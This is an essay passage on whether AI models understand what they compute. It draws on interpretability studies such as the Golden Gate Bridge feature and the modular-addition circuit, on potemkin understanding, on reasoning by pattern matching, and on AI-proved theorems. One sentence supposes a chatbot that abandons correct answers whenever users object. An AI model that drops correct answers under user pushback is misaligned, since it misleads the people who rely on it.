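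London also thinks that critics of opaque models hold them to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory behind it was false. London proposes testing each model's accuracy on particular decisions and approving it for those, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He thinks a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would endanger patients.

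In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against the charge that it is a "lethal prejudice". In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. This matters in practice because a system's extra accuracy helps no one if doctors refuse to use it.

A more direct reply to London is that explanations can expose errors, as when a readable model revealed its rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The COVID-19 networks partly support both sides. Testing them at new hospitals, as London would recommend, was enough to show that they were unreliable, but the saliency maps and swapped markers also showed what had gone wrong, which would help an engineer repair them. If the networks had relied on a posture common to sick patients everywhere, ordinary testing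 would have missed the problem, but a map that highlighted the shoulders might have made a radiologist suspicious.

Doctors are more likely to catch an error this way if the feature looks irrelevant. A radiologist can see at once that a side marker is not a symptom. The same saliency maps also highlighted the outline of the heart, which Oh and Jin also do not consider a sign of the disease. But a doctor could easily think of a reason why a serious lung infection would affect the heart, and so accept the network's evidence as medically sound.

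## Whether inner mechanisms can show understanding

A radiologist can understand a network better by finding out which parts of an X-ray it relies on, or understand a disease better by using the network to learn how the disease affects the heart. Neither shows that the network itself understands anything. Whether a network could understand anything depends partly on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that.

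### Knowing a cause and understanding why

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagined a child whose parent explains that faulty wiring caused the fire that burned down their house. The child now knows why the house burned down but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. An electrician who hears the same explanation can also say whether switching off the power would have prevented the fire, and which other houses are at risk.

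Alison Hills argued in 2016 that people who understand why something happened grasp how it depends on its causes well enough to explain it, explain similar outcomes, and work out what would follow if the cause were different. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, adds that we judge whether people understand something by what they achieve, whereas we judge whether they know a fact by how they came to believe it.

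On other accounts, understanding requires more than abilities. David Bourget argued in 2017 that grasping an idea involves thinking it consciously. If he is right, we could not establish from a model's answers or circuits that it understands unless we also knew which circuits produce consciousness. Robert Brandom ties concepts to a social practice in which speakers commit themselves to claims and give reasons when others challenge them. A chatbot that abandons correct answers whenever users object would do badly by that standard.

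*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It credits current models with "functional understanding in bounded domains", such as generalising systematically and reasoning in several steps, but not with the human kind that comes from experience. Abilities are much easier to test experimentally than consciousness or commitment, so most of the evidence concerns understanding in Hills's sense.

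### Concepts and facts

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections. They describe three levels of understanding and, for each, look for a mechanism inside language models that could make these connections.

The lowest level is conceptual understanding, which connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic examined the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. Its highest activations occurred only when that bridge was present, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at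 ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

This shows that the feature can affect the output, but ordinary text would never activate it that strongly, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature normally does. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge that researchers dispute the reliability of sparse autoencoders. Heap and others reported in 2025 that the method can find interpretable features even in networks with random weights.

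State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to form facts. When Claude 3.5 completes a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, at least two separate mechanisms contribute to the answer. The words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more probable, while the name makes "basketball" more probable and the other sports less so. Such facts stay fixed after training. For facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz rely on Othello-GPT, which updates its internal representation of the board with every move.

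In their own analysis, they reduced the probes' directions for the 64 squares to two dimensions and found that neighbouring squares lay next to each other, roughly as on a real board. They caution that probes trained on random transformations of the moves also show some of this layout, and that nobody has tested whether the network uses the layout.

By Hills's definition, a stored connection between "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco" resembles the child's knowledge more than the electrician's. It lets a model output a fact but not what the fact depends on. The highest level, principled understanding, comes closer to the electrician's knowledge because it requires a rule that connects many facts.

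### Adding on a circle

The best evidence for principled understanding comes from a very small transformer that Neel Nanda and others trained in 2023 on addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13. The network saw only some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums in training.

The model soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones, as expected if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this sudden improvement "grokking". It happened only when training also penalised large weights, a penalty that favours simple solutions.

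The researchers worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number n into an angle,

θₙ = 2πkn / 113

where k is the number of times the angles go round the circle as n runs through the 113 numbers. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the standard formulas for adding angles:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

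The network never has to subtract 113, because 126 steps round the circle end at the same point as 13 steps. It then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer 13 would score 1, but 12 and 14 would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. Larger values of k separate neighbouring numbers but give high scores to some distant ones. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k. The table shows this for 55 + 71 if the values are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

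| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The researchers tested whether the network used this method by disabling the circuit at different points in training and, separately, disabling everything else. The circuit formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums. Accuracy on new sums rose later, as the penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

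Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. It replaces thousands of separate facts with one principle, the principle is true, and it gives correct answers in new cases. The circuit is much better evidence of understanding than a high test score, because anyone who knows the circuit can see why it should work for untried sums.

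But the network can answer only a narrow range of new questions. A pupil who understands clock arithmetic can work out 55 + 71 on a clock with 100 hours. The network can't, because it has no input for the size of the clock and its angles are all multiples of 1/113 of a turn. It has a general method for one table of sums, but it can't work out how the answers depend on the size of the clock. Hills's definition sets no minimum number of kinds of new question that someone must be able to answer, so one could call this either a little understanding or none.

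Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish principles that a network learns in training from those it works out when it meets a new kind of problem. They wrote that language models usually struggled to work out new principles, citing the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the 2025 version of that test.

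### Many mechanisms at once

Large models rarely depend on a single neat circuit. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 runs several mechanisms in parallel. One estimates the sum at around 92, while others work out its final digits, and together they give 95. Knowing only one of these mechanisms would not be enough to predict the answer.

Cruder mechanisms can also interfere with a principled circuit. Researchers found a circuit in language models that processes the logical form of simple arguments, but other mechanisms respond to whether the content is plausible. As a result, models are less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than one with the same form about apples and fruit.

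Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a unifying principle or on many shortcuts. This also limits their own evidence, because finding a good circuit shows that the model can use a principle, but not that the circuit controls the answer in the cases that matter.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

If a model's mechanisms are this mixed, it might pass an exam and still fail at something any person who passed could do. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested for such cases in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

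They begin with the reason why exams work for people. An interpretation f of a concept labels every possible use of it as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

A teacher who asks keystone questions can infer from a few right answers that a pupil understands the concept. The inference fails for a model that can misunderstand the concept in ways no person does. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding a "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

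The study used definitions as its initial test of understanding. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify, generate and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers wrong |
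|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The columns differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so doubling makes a rate of 1 equal to chance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. The post halves all three rates, although the researchers had doubled only the one for classification.

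The post's more serious objection is to the keystones. Pupils do memorise definitions they cannot use, and the researchers did not test any people. Research on simple arithmetic supports this objection. People who can correctly say how to tell odd numbers from even ones still often mistake 798 for odd, so a correct definition of "even" is not a keystone for people either.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They simulated stricter keystones that required some correct classifications as well as a definition, and the models' results on further questions improved only modestly. They also give examples of errors that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. Both replies make the results more convincing, but a human comparison group would have been better evidence.

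The researchers need the assumption about people only to argue that exams designed for people are invalid for models. A model that defines a concept and then gets 40 per cent of its own examples wrong lacks an ability that Hills's definition requires, even if some people have the same problem.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were at least consistent. Each model produced an example or non-example of a concept, then judged its own work in a separate query. For GPT-4o, the two responses conflicted in 32 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 2 per cent for the reasoning model o3-mini. In an automated test on exam questions from many subjects, the models' grades for their own answers differed from the expected grades 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also fail to notice its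 mistakes. However, a calculation slip would also count as disagreement without showing that the model had misunderstood a concept.

A wrong answer can also have causes other than a lack of understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a model may fail to answer in the required format even though it gives the right completion a higher probability. The failure with rhyme might partly have a cause like this, since tokens record spelling more directly than sound.

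These models are more than a year old, but the gap between stating and using knowledge has not disappeared. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about what a character in a story knows with questions about how the character will behave or whether the behaviour is reasonable. A model might recognise that a shopper can't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, yet predict that the shopper will put it back. On one benchmark, accuracy was 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower on the questions about behaviour. The remedies tested closed part of the gap, and some of them, such as step-by-step reasoning and worked examples in the prompt, leave the weights unchanged. To the extent that those remedies work, the model already had the knowledge and was not using it.

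*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a gap between people and models does not show that the models lack a capability entirely, because people also have such capabilities to different degrees. This fits Hills's definition, since people and models can differ in how many new questions they are able to answer.

### Do people match patterns too?

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that models often match or surpass people on familiar kinds of test but get worse quickly on unfamiliar ones. It treats this as a sign of powerful pattern recognition. Critics who contrast pattern recognition with real reasoning usually assume that people reason with abstract models of the world. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested that assumption by giving 142 people and 46 language models the same everyday problems.

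In one problem, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. It is still north of Ali, because turning around doesn't move anyone. The same is true of a painting north of Ali, but both people and models did worse on problems about nearby objects such as paintings.

People were right only 71 per cent of the time on average. A second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same problems again, so carelessness does not fully explain the errors. Gemma-4-12b, an open model whose answers matched people's most closely, was right 61 per cent of the time, and its results across types of problem correlated with people's at 0.89.

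The researchers then looked for the source of this similarity among the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each problem, they wrote three versions with a relevant change, such as "north" to "south", and three with an irrelevant one, such as "painting" to "mountain". They copied each head's activations from these versions into the original run to see which changes affected the output. They could then set the heads most sensitive to relevant or irrelevant changes to zero.

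Zeroing out the heads most sensitive to irrelevant content quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Zeroing out the heads most sensitive to abstract relations had less effect than zeroing out random heads. Studdiford and Lupyan found a similar pattern across 15 models and concluded that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching.

The evidence about models is fairly strong because it includes interventions, but the conclusion about people is an inference from similar answers. Two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons, just as the hallway light models gave the same outputs by different methods.

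Some of the apparent mistakes may be sensible guesses about what the writer meant. When told that coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of people said that the coffee would get colder. Fewer than 1 per cent said the same of stew. Readers may have assumed that the story mentioned the stove because Ali was about to heat the stew. That guess still depends on content, because people heat stew on a stove more often than coffee, so this explanation is compatible with much of what Studdiford and Lupyan say about background knowledge.

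If they are right, finding that a model matches patterns does not show that it lacks something people use in everyday reasoning. But people can sometimes step back, notice that a painting hasn't moved, and correct themselves. Beckmann and Queloz consider this ability to override shortcuts in favour of simpler principles an important part of mature human understanding. The strongest models in the comparison, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, were right 90 and 87 per cent of the time, and their answers resembled people's less closely. They may be better at overriding shortcuts, or may just have learned better patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan draw no firm conclusion about how these models reached their answers.

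### A proof with a new construction

Mathematical discovery is harder to explain if models only repeat patterns from their training. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Roughly, it states that if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. Most computer scientists expect that no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems.

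Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Proofs in this field often encode a possible solution as a long table, so that a few checks can detect most errors. Moshkovitz knew the standard codes for this purpose, and the new recursive construction was not one of them.

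Other AI results look more like new combinations of existing ideas. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians also make discoveries this way, so combining existing ideas is not evidence against understanding.

A correct verdict on the Unique Games Conjecture would have shown very little, because anyone could have guessed it. Moshkovitz had never doubted the conjecture was true. The proof is much better evidence because it contains reasons, and the program Lean checked that they are valid. The model also can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written.

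Blind search could not have found the proof either. Even a 100-step proof with ten choices at each step would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than any computer could check. Something must have directed the search towards promising steps. The success is therefore good evidence that the system contained much usable information about how mathematical ideas depend on each other.

A correct proof does not show where the information used to find it was or what form it took. The model may have had a compact idea of why the proof works, or it may have combined many local rules about which steps tend to help, with a checker rejecting the failures. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. That length is a poor measure of how compact the ideas are, because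 formal proofs spell out steps that mathematicians normally skip. The title is ironic, since "stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models from 2021.

The writing in the Unique Games paper counts somewhat against understanding, because Hills's definition includes the ability to explain, though many good mathematicians also write badly. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It used earlier results without saying why known impossibility proofs did not rule out their use, and many of its citations were irrelevant. However, when she asked the model Astra for sensible statements of what a central part of the construction achieves, it assembled them from claims scattered across the paper.

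More questions would help, even if nobody could inspect the model's internals. One could change an assumption and ask which step of the proof fails, or ask whether the new code works for a related problem and why. A system would meet Hills's definition if it reliably answered many such questions whose answers it could not have found in its training text. Requiring a particular mechanism as well would hold the system to a stricter standard than mathematicians, whom we credit with understanding a proof without inspecting their brains.

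With people, though, we know from long experience which abilities go together. Someone who can prove a deep theorem can nearly always handle its simpler consequences. But the network that forecast orbits almost perfectly did badly when researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces. Until we have similar experience with models, each new kind of question needs its own test. Evidence about a model's mechanism can reduce the number of tests, as it did for addition modulo 113, but only if that mechanism also controls the answers to the new questions. Nobody has yet published an account of such a mechanism in the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture.
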